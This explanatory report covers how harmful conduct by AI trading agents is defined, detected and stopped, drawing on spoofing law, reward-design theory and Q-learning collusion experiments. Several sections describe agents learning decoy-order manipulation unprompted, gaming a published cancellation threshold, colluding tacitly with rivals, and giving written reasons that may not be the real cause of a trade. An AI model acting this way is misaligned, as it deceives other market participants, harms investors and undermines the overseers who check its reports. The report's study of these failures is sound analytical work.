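# Specifying and monitoring harmful behaviour by AI systems in finance and other fast, complex domains

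## How AI agents trade and who oversees them

Automated trading means using computer programs to decide on or carry out trades in financial markets. Most of these programs follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. An AI agent is an AI system with more freedom, which chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without approval of each step. A fund manager might ask an agent to buy a stock as cheaply as possible before the market closes that day, and let it decide which orders to send and when.

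An AI trading agent may lose its owner's money, mislead other traders, settle into keeping prices high alongside rival agents, or join a wave of selling that no single seller wanted. None of these harms is unique to AI. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England committee that watches for risks to the whole financial system, made this point in a November 2026 speech, summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He said AI agents may bring a "new age of delegation", but the danger that a delegate's aims differ from those of the person who appointed it is an old one. Agents do change the speed and number of decisions, which affects who can notice a bad one and stop it.

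### One order, from decision to execution

Suppose an agent that manages money for a pension fund decides to buy 10,000 shares of a company. The shares trade on an exchange, which keeps an order book, a list of the unfilled offers to buy and sell an asset at each price. At that moment the book might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Shares that others offer to buy | Price | Shares that others offer to sell |
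|---|---|---|
| | £10.05 | 5,000 |
| | £10.03 | 4,000 |
| | £10.02 | 3,000 |
| 3,500 | £10.00 | |
| 4,000 | £9.99 | |

If the agent asks for all 10,000 shares at once, it gets 3,000 at £10.02, 4,000 at £10.03 and the last 3,000 at £10.05. It pays £100,330 in all, and the cheapest offer rises from £10.02 to £10.05. Traders call the change in price caused by a trade its price impact. Its size depends on liquidity, which is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price much. With ten times as many shares on offer at each price, the whole order would have gone through at £10.02.

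Many of the offers in a typical order book come from market makers, firms that offer to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the gap between the two prices. They can withdraw an offer within a fraction of a second, and they tend to do so when prices jump or they suspect the other side knows something they don't. The depth of an order book is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone could sell in a panic.

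To reduce its price impact, the agent will probably split the purchase, say into fifty orders of 200 shares over several hours. Other traders use programs to look for this pattern, and if they find it they may buy first and sell to the agent at a higher price. The cost of the thirtieth order then depends on what those traders inferred from the first twenty-nine. A developer cannot look up an order's effect in advance, because the same order has different effects on different days and among different competitors.

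Each small order passes through several stages. The firm's own software first checks it against the firm's limits. This is called a pre-trade control, and regulations in the major markets require some of these checks. A broker with the right to trade on the exchange then checks the order again and passes it on, though large trading firms are often members of the exchange and need no broker. The exchange's matching engine compares the order with those in the book and, usually in well under a millisecond, fills it or adds it to the book. The exchange then publishes the change, and other programs respond to it. The transfer of shares and money follows a day or two later.

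### Where an automated trader's behaviour comes from

The simplest automated traders follow fixed rules, such as buying 200 shares whenever the price falls 1% below its average over the past hour. If such a program does something strange, an engineer can find the line of code responsible. The program can still be unsafe, because its rule also applies in conditions the programmer didn't anticipate and may interact badly with someone else's rule. These programs hardly count as AI agents, but they matter here because most recorded accidents in automated trading, and most of the regulation that followed, concern them.

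In reinforcement learning nobody writes the trading rule. The developer writes a reward, and the system tries actions, typically in a simulated market, and repeats those that earned more of it. For the pension fund's purchase the reward could be the sum, over all the small orders, of

q × (p₀ − p)

where q is the number of shares in an order, p the price paid and p₀ the price when the purchase began. Taking p₀ as £10.01, halfway between the best offers to buy and to sell, the agent that bought everything at once would score minus £230. An agent that split the order well would score better, and after very many attempts training would favour splitting. The formula has no term for whether an order misled another trader, so misleading orders cost the agent nothing in training, and if they lower p they pay. The finished system is a neural network, a large set of numbers that turns a description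 of the market into an action. A reviewer can test how it behaves but cannot read its rule off the page.

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and can reason over instructions and, given tools, act on them. The tools are ordinary software functions that fetch a price, search the news or place an order. Robinhood, an American broker for private investors, opened its platform to agents built on LLMs in May 2026, and The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card* describes the arrangement. The customer links an agent of their choice to Robinhood's servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an interface for connecting AI models to outside software. The agent trades in an account separate from the customer's main portfolio and can spend only what the customer has paid into it. The customer receives an alert for each trade, can preview orders, and can disconnect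 the agent at any time.

By September customers no longer needed technical skill. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a user picked a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and typed instructions in plain English. The instructions ranged from buying $200 of Ford stock to a standing strategy of looking for opportunities overnight.

An LLM agent's behaviour depends on its training, the customer's instruction and whatever it reads while it works, so a false news story can change what it buys. It may write out its reasons, which helps a reviewer, but those reasons may not be the real cause of the trade. An LLM may also take seconds or minutes over a decision that a fixed rule makes in microseconds. A firm can get round this delay by having an LLM pick the stock, a system trained by reinforcement learning split the order, and fixed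 rules block anything over a limit. An engineer who wants to explain one bad trade may then have to examine all three components and the handoffs between them.

### Who can see an order and who can stop it

Four sorts of organisation stand between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | Time it needs |
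|---|---|---|---|
| The firm that runs the agent | The agent's instructions, code and logs, and the firm's holdings everywhere | One order, one agent, or all of the firm's trading | Microseconds for an automatic check, seconds to minutes for a person |
| The broker | Its own clients' orders and balances, but not what they do through other brokers | A client's order or a client's access | Microseconds to milliseconds for a check, minutes to cut a client off |
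| The trading venue | Every order and trade on its own book, and which member sent it | An order, a member's access, or all trading in an asset | Microseconds to seconds for automatic rules, days or weeks for an inquiry |
| The supervisor (a public authority) | Reports from many firms and venues, and any records it demands | A firm's business, by order, fine or ban | About a day for routine data, months or years for a case |

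Overseers that see more of the market are slower to respond. Suppose the pension fund's agent buys through two brokers on two exchanges. Each broker and each exchange sees half of the activity, and none of them knows why the agent is buying. The firm knows the purpose but cannot see what rival firms are doing. Only the supervisor can combine all this information, and it can do so only after the trading day has ended.

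People are slow even when they have the right information. A person takes about a quarter of a second to react to a flash of light, and in that time a program that takes 50 microseconds to process each order could send 5,000 orders. The first response to a fast agent therefore has to be automatic, and a person decides beforehand what it will be.

Under guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms behave, firms and their senior managers remain responsible for an AI system whether they built it or bought it, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms must be able to show that they understand how much autonomy the system has, what risks it creates, and which controls would contain those risks in real time and under stress. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports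 that the FCA is also trying to respond faster itself by developing an AI agent, a "market first responder", to supervise around 9,000 small firms that report transactions in wholesale markets, though no results from it are public yet.

### How much firms have handed over

The best evidence on autonomy comes from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other companies replied, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80% had deployed AI agents and a further 14% planned to within a year.

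The survey uses "agent" broadly, which makes the headline figure sound more dramatic than it is. The same share of firms, 80%, used agents for decision support, where the system recommends and a person decides. Agents carried out actions within predefined rules at 46% of firms, and had conditional autonomy at 22%, meaning certain actions needed a person's approval. Only 2%, about two of the 105 firms sampled, had agents with broad autonomy, able to start and complete actions with limited real-time human involvement. The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can run several kinds of agent.

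DIGIT reports that office productivity and coding were the most common uses, and that no more than 9% of respondents let agents take actions such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers, or planned to in the coming year. Since the sample includes insurers and others that may trade little, 9% is not an adoption rate for trading firms. Legal 500 adds that the results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector. They are also weak evidence of a trend. The share of respondents using AI in any form rose from 75% in 2024 to 86%, but the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions changed. The 2024 survey, which covered 118 firms according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, also gave a figure of 2% for full autonomy, but that was a share of AI uses, whereas the new figure is a share of firms.

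The figure for agents is lower in a global survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* cites it for the claim that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI. The word "use" overstates adoption. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the same survey as finding that over half of firms were experimenting and around 21% had moved beyond the pilot stage.

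Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, concluded in June 2026 that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research (Breeden (2026), *Agents of change*). She relied on a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, and added that firms' use of AI could change quickly. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to November reporting in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a summary of *Financial Times* coverage by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The summary doesn't define "AI", but it can hardly mean every trading algorithm, since large firms have run those for decades.

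Firms that are cautious about autonomy do not necessarily monitor their systems closely. DIGIT notes that 94% of the full-survey respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, and for such systems 81% of firms relied on the vendor's assurances and contract terms, according to Legal 500. Only 24% claimed a deep understanding of the third-party systems they use, 凤凰网 reports. A firm that uses a supplier's model may therefore know little about it, even though the firm can see its agent's orders. Supply is also concentrated. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the three largest sellers of access to AI models account for 54% of reported relationships, and the three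 largest cloud and computing providers for 79%.

Private investors have gone further than the professionals. According to Robinhood figures reported by Roberts, more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts by late September 2026, and agents were transacting on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. Those customers are about 0.5% of Robinhood's roughly 29 million, and their accounts need not hold money or trade. The transactions average about 200 per account per day, so either a minority of very busy agents makes most of them, or the count includes more than completed trades.

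Robinhood lets customers cap how much an agent trades at a time and choose whether to require their approval before each transaction. A customer who doesn't require approval gives the agent roughly what the British survey calls broad autonomy, over a limited sum. That customer also takes the firm's place in the table above, but has no risk department or overnight staff. Roberts finds it unclear who would be legally liable if something went wrong. Robinhood says that hosting an agent is not financial advice.

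The sums in each account may be small, but there are already too many transactions for people to review. Spending ten seconds on each of 30 million daily transactions would take more than 10,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts. Breeden similarly concluded that, for agents in general, keeping a person in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic, and that the question for financial stability becomes whether the system can "observe and contain" what agents do.

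### Defining harm, detecting it and stopping it

Overseeing a trading agent consists of defining the harm, detecting it, and stopping it in time. The definition has to come first because detection and containment depend on knowing what to look for.

Harmful trading is difficult to define because it uses the same actions as harmless trading. The pension fund's agent moved the price by three pence and did nothing wrong. Another agent might place and cancel orders to move the price by the same amount, and the law would treat that as manipulation if the orders gave a false picture of supply or demand. To tell the two apart, an overseer needs to know what else the agent did, on which venues, and perhaps why. No single organisation in the chain has all of this information while trading is under way. Stopping a harmful agent in time can mean acting within microseconds or within hours, depending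 on the case, without blocking the far larger number of harmless orders.

How a rule defines a harm largely determines how quickly anyone can stop it. A computer can enforce a ban on orders above 50,000 shares before an order leaves the firm, because it only has to compare two numbers. Enforcing a ban on orders meant to deceive requires evidence of intent, which investigators may need months to gather.

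## Why harmful conduct is hard to define in advance

A rule can prohibit an action, an intent or an effect. That choice determines which harms the rule covers and whether a machine could check its own orders against the rule.

### Prohibiting an action, an intent or an effect

Action rules, which ban listed acts, are the easiest for a machine to obey. One example is in the Commodity Exchange Act, the American law on futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now) and similar products. Section 4c(a)(5)(A) makes it illegal to "violate bids or offers", which means buying above the lowest available offer or selling below the highest available bid. Kluchenek (2013), in *Deterring Disruption*, and the regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), both read this as strict liability, so a trader can break the rule whatever their state of mind. To comply, a program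 only needs to compare its own order with the best price in the order book. An action rule covers every instance of the listed act, including accidents. It misses harmful acts that nobody thought to list, and it also covers harmless acts of the same form. For example, a ban on cancelling orders within a second would stop some manipulators but would also block harmless cancellations by a great many market makers.

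A rule based on intent can cover tricks its drafters never imagined, and it does not penalise honest traders whose orders happen to mislead someone. But it misses unintended harm, and intended harm when the intent cannot be proved. To comply with the rule, a program would need information about the purpose of each order. A programmer can supply this for a fixed trading rule, but a trained neural network contains no written statement of purpose.

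An effect rule might prohibit pushing a price to an artificial level. It covers both accidents and new methods, and enforcing it requires no evidence about anyone's state of mind. It does not cover failed attempts unless it extends to likely effects, and violations are hard to distinguish from honest trades, which also move prices. To obey the rule, an agent would have to predict how other traders will react and what the price would have been without its order, a price nobody can observe even afterwards.

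Legislators often combine the three. Section 4c(a)(5)(B), quoted in the CFTC's *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), combines a state of mind with an effect by prohibiting "intentional or reckless disregard" for orderly trading in the closing period. Section 4c(a)(5)(C), on spoofing, depends on intent.

### Two identical order logs

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, to mislead others about supply or demand. In the order book from the previous section, the best bid was £10.00 for 3,500 shares and the cheapest offer was £10.02. In this invented example, a market maker and a spoofer each find this book on different mornings and leave the same log.

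| Time after 10:00 | Entry in both logs | Market maker's reason | Spoofer's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Offers 500 shares at £10.01 | It has only 500 shares to sell | It wants more than the £10.00 that others are bidding |
| 4 ms | Bids for 5,000 shares at £10.00 | It would gladly own 5,000 more at that price | It wants demand to look strong |
| 310 ms | Sells 500 shares at £10.01 | A buyer accepted the offer | A buyer saw the demand and decided not to wait |
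| 312 ms | Cancels the bid for 5,000 | Share-index futures fell a millisecond ago, so £10.00 is now too much | The bid has served its purpose, and someone might accept it |

The large bid raises the visible demand at £10.00 from 3,500 shares to 8,500. The spoofer earns £5 more than it would have by selling at £10.00, which is worthwhile only for a program that can repeat the trick all day. Both bids were real in one sense, because while each was open, for 308 milliseconds, anyone could have sold 5,000 shares to the trader who placed it.

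An investigator could tell the two apart with a record of futures prices at 311 milliseconds, the code that triggered the cancellation, messages between the trader and the programmer, or the trader's behaviour over thousands of similar orders, but the log contains none of these.

### How American and European law would judge the logs

The American definition of spoofing is "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". On that definition the spoofer broke the law at 4 milliseconds, when it placed the bid, and the market maker never did. (The definition covers futures and similar contracts. American share trading comes under securities law, where fraud and manipulation usually require intent too.)

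The best-known test of this definition was the prosecution of Michael Coscia, a futures trader. In 2011 he commissioned two programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large ones on the other. In one round of copper trading, they sold five contracts at a price that his large buy orders had pushed up, then bought five at a price that sell orders for 184 contracts had pushed down. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Over about ten weeks, the programs repeated this tens of thousands of times and earned him $1.4 million. A jury convicted him, the judge sentenced him to three years in prison, and the federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction and sentence in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

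Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and that nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs. The judges replied that the difference is what the trader intends when placing the order. A lawful trader is willing to let the order trade and cancels only if something happens later, whereas a spoofer never intends the order to trade.

That distinction is harder to apply to software than it sounds, because Coscia's programs also cancelled orders only under certain conditions. They withdrew the large orders after a set time, when a large order began to fill, or when the small order had filled completely. The judges reasoned that these conditions together kept a large order open only while nobody traded with it, and even then only briefly. This reading fitted the trading record on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where 35.61% of his small orders traded, against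 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer also testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". The jury could therefore infer intent from the code, the trading statistics and the programmer's testimony, which together gave it much more evidence than a single log would.

American courts have stayed with this approach. In *United States v. Michael Nowak* (2025), three former JPMorgan traders in precious metals futures appealed their convictions to the Seventh Circuit. Bloomberg Law's *Former JPMorgan Traders’ Spoofing Convictions Affirmed on Appeal* (2025) reports their argument that the other parties had received "exactly what they paid for", since spoofing distorts supply and demand but leaves the contract itself unchanged. The court upheld the convictions, because a trade on accurate terms can still be fraudulent if a deceptive order brought it about.

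Under Article 12(1)(a) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, manipulation includes placing an order that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secures a price at an artificial level. This definition does not refer to the trader's purpose. Article 12(2)(c) expressly applies it to placing and cancelling orders by algorithm. A trader has a defence if it can establish both that it had legitimate reasons and that it followed a market practice the authorities have formally accepted. Intent matters in criminal law, because a companion directive requires member states to treat manipulation as a crime at least when it is serious and intentional.

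An EU authority can fine a firm for misleading orders without proving that anyone meant to mislead, but a case under the American spoofing provision requires that proof. The CFTC guidance quoted in *U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Oystacher et al* requires intent "beyond recklessness". A separate CFTC rule covers reckless deception, but it still requires that someone was reckless.

The European test only partly avoids the problem of the two logs. The market maker's bid signalled that someone would buy 5,000 shares at £10.00, which was true until 311 milliseconds, while the spoofer's identical bid was false from the start. To decide whether the signal was false, an authority still has to find out whether the bidder was willing to buy, which is very close to asking what the bidder intended.

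### When nobody chose the strategy

Suppose the pension fund's agent, trained on the reward q × (p₀ − p), learns that it can buy more cheaply if it first places a large sell order and then withdraws it. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites academic studies in which agents found manipulative strategies without human direction. The American provision applies to "any person", and the agent is not a person, so a prosecutor has to find a human who intended the cancellations. The developer intended to cut the cost of purchases, the fund manager wanted the shares before the close, and the executives approved a system that had done well in tests. All of them can truthfully deny that they planned to deceive anyone.

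LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) argues that scienter, the legal term for a guilty state of mind, is harder to analyse when no individual formed the intent. In Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm, sees a direct threat to this doctrine, which is built around someone who means to mislead the market.

A manager who notices the pattern of decoy orders and leaves the agent running knows what the orders do, and a court could infer intent from that. But if liability begins with discovery, a firm has a reason not to look. American criminal law limits this way of avoiding liability by treating deliberate avoidance of a fact much like knowledge of it, though a prosecutor must then show that the defendant suspected the truth.

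Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, sorts the possibilities by how far people are involved. An AI system can be the victim of manipulation, cause harm as an unintended side effect, serve a person who deliberately misuses it, or manipulate on its own. An intent test works well for deliberate misuse, because a person such as Coscia can be put on trial, but badly for an agent that developed the strategy itself. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl, in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, conclude that existing rules only partly capture the added risks of AI trading.

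One could try to replace intent with something measurable in the agent. A tester could run the agent in a simulated market, vary only whether its small order fills, and see whether it then cancels the large one. This would reveal a rule like Coscia's even in a neural network that nobody can interpret, but it would not prove deception. A trader who can afford only one of two trades may place both orders and cancel one when the other fills, and brokers offer a standard order type for this. An LLM agent's written reasons would not settle whether it meant to deceive either.

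### Proposed repairs and their costs

Lawmakers could accept recklessness in place of intent. A firm would then be liable if it knew of a serious risk that its agent would mislead other traders and ran the agent anyway. This standard would cover a manager who ignored a warning. But it would still require somebody to have known of the risk, so the firms that test least would have the best defence. It would also expose honest market makers to liability, since they know that some of their cancelled quotes will have misled somebody.

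A duty to test would address deliberate ignorance. EU rules already require firms to test trading algorithms before using them, and Ropes & Gray recommends regular audits and clear records of what the user intended. But a test needs a definition of failure, so its designer must still define harmful conduct in advance. If the test counts orders cancelled within a second, training will favour agents that wait slightly longer. A simulated market also contains only the competitors that the tester thought to include. An agent may pass without gaming the test, then learn or encounter something different among real competitors.

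If liability depends on the effects of conduct, no one has to prove intent. Azzutti proposes a "harm-centric" definition of manipulation and several layers of criminal and administrative liability. Under such a system, a regulator could fine a firm for causing harm, and courts could reserve prison for people who intended it.

The main drawback of liability for effects is that it can punish honest trading. Suppose a market maker earns £5 each time it quotes, sells and cancels as in the table. If each cancellation carries a one in 100,000 chance of a wrongful £1 million fine, the expected cost is £10 and the market maker loses money. It will quote smaller amounts, widen the gap between its buying and selling prices or stop quoting, and the pension fund will then pay more for its shares. (These figures are invented, but the result holds whenever the expected fine exceeds the profit on a quote.)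 Allowing a defence of legitimate reasons reduces this problem for a human trader, who can explain why a bid was cancelled. A firm that trades using a neural network may be unable to give the network's reasons, even when the trading was honest.

None of these repairs is better than the others in every respect. Administrative liability for effects, with modest penalties, seems the best available way to address manipulation that nobody planned, provided regulators can tell misleading orders from ordinary cancellations fairly reliably. If they can't, the penalties will also fall on legitimate market making.

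### Contracts and rewards that leave things out

A developer who writes a reward has much the same problem as a legislator. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward with an employment contract. The ideal contract would set the worker's pay for every action in every circumstance, but economists and lawyers concluded decades ago that nobody can write one. People fail to foresee some circumstances, find others too expensive to spell out, and leave out facts that no court could verify. They also leave some gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or to let a court decide later.

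Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a parallel for each of these in AI. Developers cannot foresee everything, engineering time costs money, and for some human values there is no known way to write a reward. Misleading orders are mostly a problem of the last kind. A developer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each one, but the software would then need to measure what other traders believed when they saw the order. A reward that looks complete may therefore omit what makes an order unlawful.

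Human contracts work despite their gaps because they come with implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take the example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, since its reward includes no penalty for breaking vases. A human mover walks around the vase, even without a contract term about vases, because the mover knows that breaking it would bring blame, a bill or dismissal. Similarly, a human trader told to buy cheaply understands that deception is not allowed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need some ability to predict what a community would condemn. LLMs developed since the paper can explain the law on spoofing on request, but an agent under pressure may not act on that explanation.

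Strengthening the reward for the measurable part of a job can worsen the overall result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this point from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who give the example of a school that pays teachers by test scores. Teachers respond by spending more time on test preparation and less on creative thinking, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may serve pupils better. Similarly, a trading agent's purchase price can be measured to the penny, but the honesty of its orders can't be measured as precisely. A developer could reduce the agent's incentive to place decoy orders by not rewarding savings beyond some ordinary amount, though the fund would then lose some legitimate savings.

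### A theorem about incomplete objectives

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when leaving something out of an AI system's objective is ruinous rather than harmless. In its model, the world has L attributes, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state of the world s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. The person gives a robot a fixed reward that depends on only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L. The robot then keeps changing the world until the reward is as high as possible.

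The theorem requires that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states at least as good as u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or bad. Under this condition, optimising any fixed reward that omits an attribute eventually brings the person's utility below u, however low u is, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, some incomplete reward need not lead to such a loss.

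In a simple invented example, people value both the savings an agent makes on its purchases, a, and the degree to which other traders can rely on the order book, b, so their utility is U = a + b. Possible outcomes must satisfy 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ ≤ 16, so each further gain in one attribute requires giving up more of the other. The agent is rewarded only for a.

| Savings (a) | Reliability (b) | Utility (a + b) |
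|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.9 | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| 3.99 | −3.2 | 0.8 |
| 3.999 | −6.5 | −2.5 |

At first the agent makes people better off, because it trades a little reliability for a lot of savings. After a = 3, further trades make them worse off. Between the third row and the last, savings rise by about 0.1 and reliability falls by 6.6. The reward rises in every row, so a developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement.

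Learning the reward from human choices may not solve this. People value some things for their own sake and others only as a means to something else, and a learned reward can mix the two. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a deliberately simple example in which even a slight mixture causes severe misalignment. A trading agent that learned from experts who like to hold spare cash, for instance, might hoard cash long after it had stopped being useful.

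### Do markets meet the theorem's assumptions?

Markets clearly meet the assumption that the reward leaves out something people value. They plausibly meet the assumption about trade-offs too, at least once an agent has used up the honest ways of saving money, such as splitting an order patiently, which need not mislead anyone. The danger begins when the remaining savings come mostly from deception, and nobody knows in advance when that will happen.

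Other assumptions of the theorem also fail in financial markets. It assumes that the robot can optimise without end, but a trading agent has a budget, order limits and finite training. It also assumes that the omitted attribute can fall very far. The damage in a single stock is limited because the price cannot go below zero and the exchange can halt trading. The limit for a whole financial system is less clear. Finally, the model has one robot acting on a passive world, whereas other traders may learn to ignore decoys, leave the market, or start using decoys of their own.

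The theorem therefore does not prove that trading agents will ruin markets, but utility can start to fall long before the extreme losses that the theorem guarantees. In the table, utility is already falling at a = 3.9, a point that an agent of limited ability could reach, so a rising reward is weak evidence that an agent is doing good.

The reward need not stay fixed, since firms do retrain their agents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person can guarantee steady improvement by repeatedly adjusting the reward to favour the attributes that matter most at that moment, provided the agent meets two conditions. It must not sacrifice the other attributes for nothing, and the speed at which it changes the world, multiplied by the time between adjustments, must be small enough that the current reward remains a good guide until the next adjustment.

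Trading agents often fail to meet this speed condition. One round of Coscia's scheme took two-thirds of a second. Even if a firm revises the reward every evening, the reward is effectively fixed during a round that short.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the agent leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. They acknowledge that this is hard to do, and it is harder in a market, because every order changes what other traders see and every trade is meant to change who owns the shares.

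### Why speed and interconnection widen the gap

Whether an order is honest can depend on facts that change faster than anyone can rewrite a rule. In the example of the two logs, the market maker's cancellation was reasonable because futures had fallen on another exchange one millisecond earlier. A rule precise enough to allow it would have to refer to prices on other venues and rely on clocks that agree to within a millisecond. The significance of an order's size can change just as quickly. A bid for 5,000 shares is unremarkable when the book holds 50,000 at that price, but it dominates the book if most of those orders disappear a second later.

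An order's effect also depends on programs that its sender cannot inspect. Coscia's programmer understood his task as getting "a reaction from the other algorithms". The decoys worked because other firms' software used imbalances in the order book to predict price movements. The same orders would not have misled traders who ignored those imbalances. To tell whether an agent's orders are misleading, a developer therefore needs to know how rival firms' software responds to them, which those firms keep secret and change often.

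Publishing a rule changes the behaviour it was written for. One study presented at Coscia's spoofing trial found that only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, against 65% of those from other high-frequency traders. A one-second minimum for large orders would have caught nearly all of his. It would also have affected up to 35% of the other traders' large orders, although some of those probably ended in a trade rather than a cancellation. Once the rule was public, a spoofer could hold each decoy order for 1.01 seconds and accept a somewhat higher risk that it would trade. An AI agent trained with the minimum as a fixed limit could learn the same tactic without anyone deciding to evade the rule.

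Regulators could keep the time threshold secret, but criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids. Coscia's lawyers argued that the spoofing provision failed to do this, but the judges held that its definition, which is based on intent, gave enough notice. Traders would also find it hard to evade that definition by waiting a hundredth of a second longer before cancelling an order.

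## How learning agents arrive at collusion, manipulation and rule-breaking

An agent trained by trial and error can learn to compete less with its rivals, or to push a price too high, even if its developer intended neither. The most detailed evidence comes from experiments with Q-learning, an old and simple form of reinforcement learning in which researchers can inspect everything the agent has learned. Agents built on LLMs can reach similar results much faster, because their training text already covers cartels and insider trading.

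### How a Q-learning agent learns

A Q-learning agent keeps a table. Each row stands for a state, meaning a situation the agent can recognise, and each column for an action it can take. The number in a cell, Q(s,a), is the agent's current estimate of the profit that will follow, now and later, if it takes action a in state s. After every trade the agent revises one cell:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′)]

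Here r is the reward, which for a trader is the profit on the trade just made. The next state is s′, and max Q(s′,a′) is the highest number in that state's row across the available actions a′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later profit counts compared with profit now. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate, so the new number is a weighted average of the old estimate and the latest experience.

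Suppose two traders regularly receive the same news about what a share is worth. Each can trade on it aggressively, with a large order, or with restraint. In this invented example, one of them recognises two market states, calm if the last news moved the price moderately and sharp if it moved the price a lot. That trader uses α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and its table starts like this.

| State | Aggressive | Restrained |
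|---|---|---|
| Calm | 50 | 50 |
| Sharp | 30 | 20 |

In the calm state the trader tries an aggressive order and earns 8. The large order moves the price a lot, so the next state is sharp, where the best number is 30. The calm, aggressive cell becomes

0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (8 + 0.9 × 30) = 48.5

Some time later the market is calm again and the trader tries restraint. It earns only 6, but the market stays calm, where the best number is 50. The calm, restrained cell becomes

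0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × (6 + 0.9 × 50) = 50.1

Although aggressive trading earned more money, it now has the lower score because it led to a state in which the trader expects to earn less. The table has no entry for the other trader, and the formula contains nothing about cooperation. If the other trader's behaviour makes the sharp state unprofitable, this affects the table only through lower profits.

An agent that always chose the action with the highest score would never discover that another action had become better. Learning agents therefore choose at random some of the time (exploration) and use their best-scoring action the rest of the time (exploitation). Developers usually reduce the share of random choices towards zero during training.

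### A market with room for a cartel

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put Q-learning agents into a simulated market based on a standard economic model of informed trading. In each period, a new asset trades once and then pays out its true value v. In the main experiment, two agents play speculators who know v in advance. They can't see each other's orders or communicate.

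The market has three other kinds of participant. A noise trader buys or sells a random amount for reasons unrelated to the asset's value. A group of investors buys when the price is below the asset's long-run average and sells when it is above, regardless of news. These investors could be institutions hedging a risk or private investors who follow chart patterns. A market maker sees the combined orders of the speculators and the noise trader, but not who sent them, and sets a price that balances the cost of holding inventory against the cost of mispricing the asset.

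A speculator who buys x units of an asset worth v at price p earns (v − p)x. Buying raises p, so each speculator's order cuts into the other's profit. Suppose the asset is worth 1 on average but 2 this time, and each unit bought raises the price by 0.002, roughly the figure in the main experiment. Leaving out noise, the model's formulas give these results.

| | Units each buys | Price | Profit for each |
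|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 167 | 1.67 | 55.6 |
| Perfect cartel | 125 | 1.50 | 62.5 |
| One abandons the cartel | 188 and 125 | 1.63 | 70.3 and 46.9 |

Both speculators do better in a cartel than in competition, but each could do better still by trading more while the other holds back. Because of this temptation, economists have generally expected human cartels to need communication. In the table, the price moves two-thirds of the way from 1 to 2 under competition but only half of the way under a cartel, so other investors learn less about the asset's value from its price when the speculators collude.

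Dou and colleagues measure collusion by where profits fall between these two benchmarks:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (cartel profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel.

Each agent's state consisted of the previous price, the previous asset's value and the current asset's value. With 31 price levels, 10 possible values for each asset and 15 order sizes, the table had 46,500 cells. The agents used a learning rate of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.95. Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment and ended a session only when neither agent's strategy had changed for a million periods in a row. Across their experiments, this took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods.

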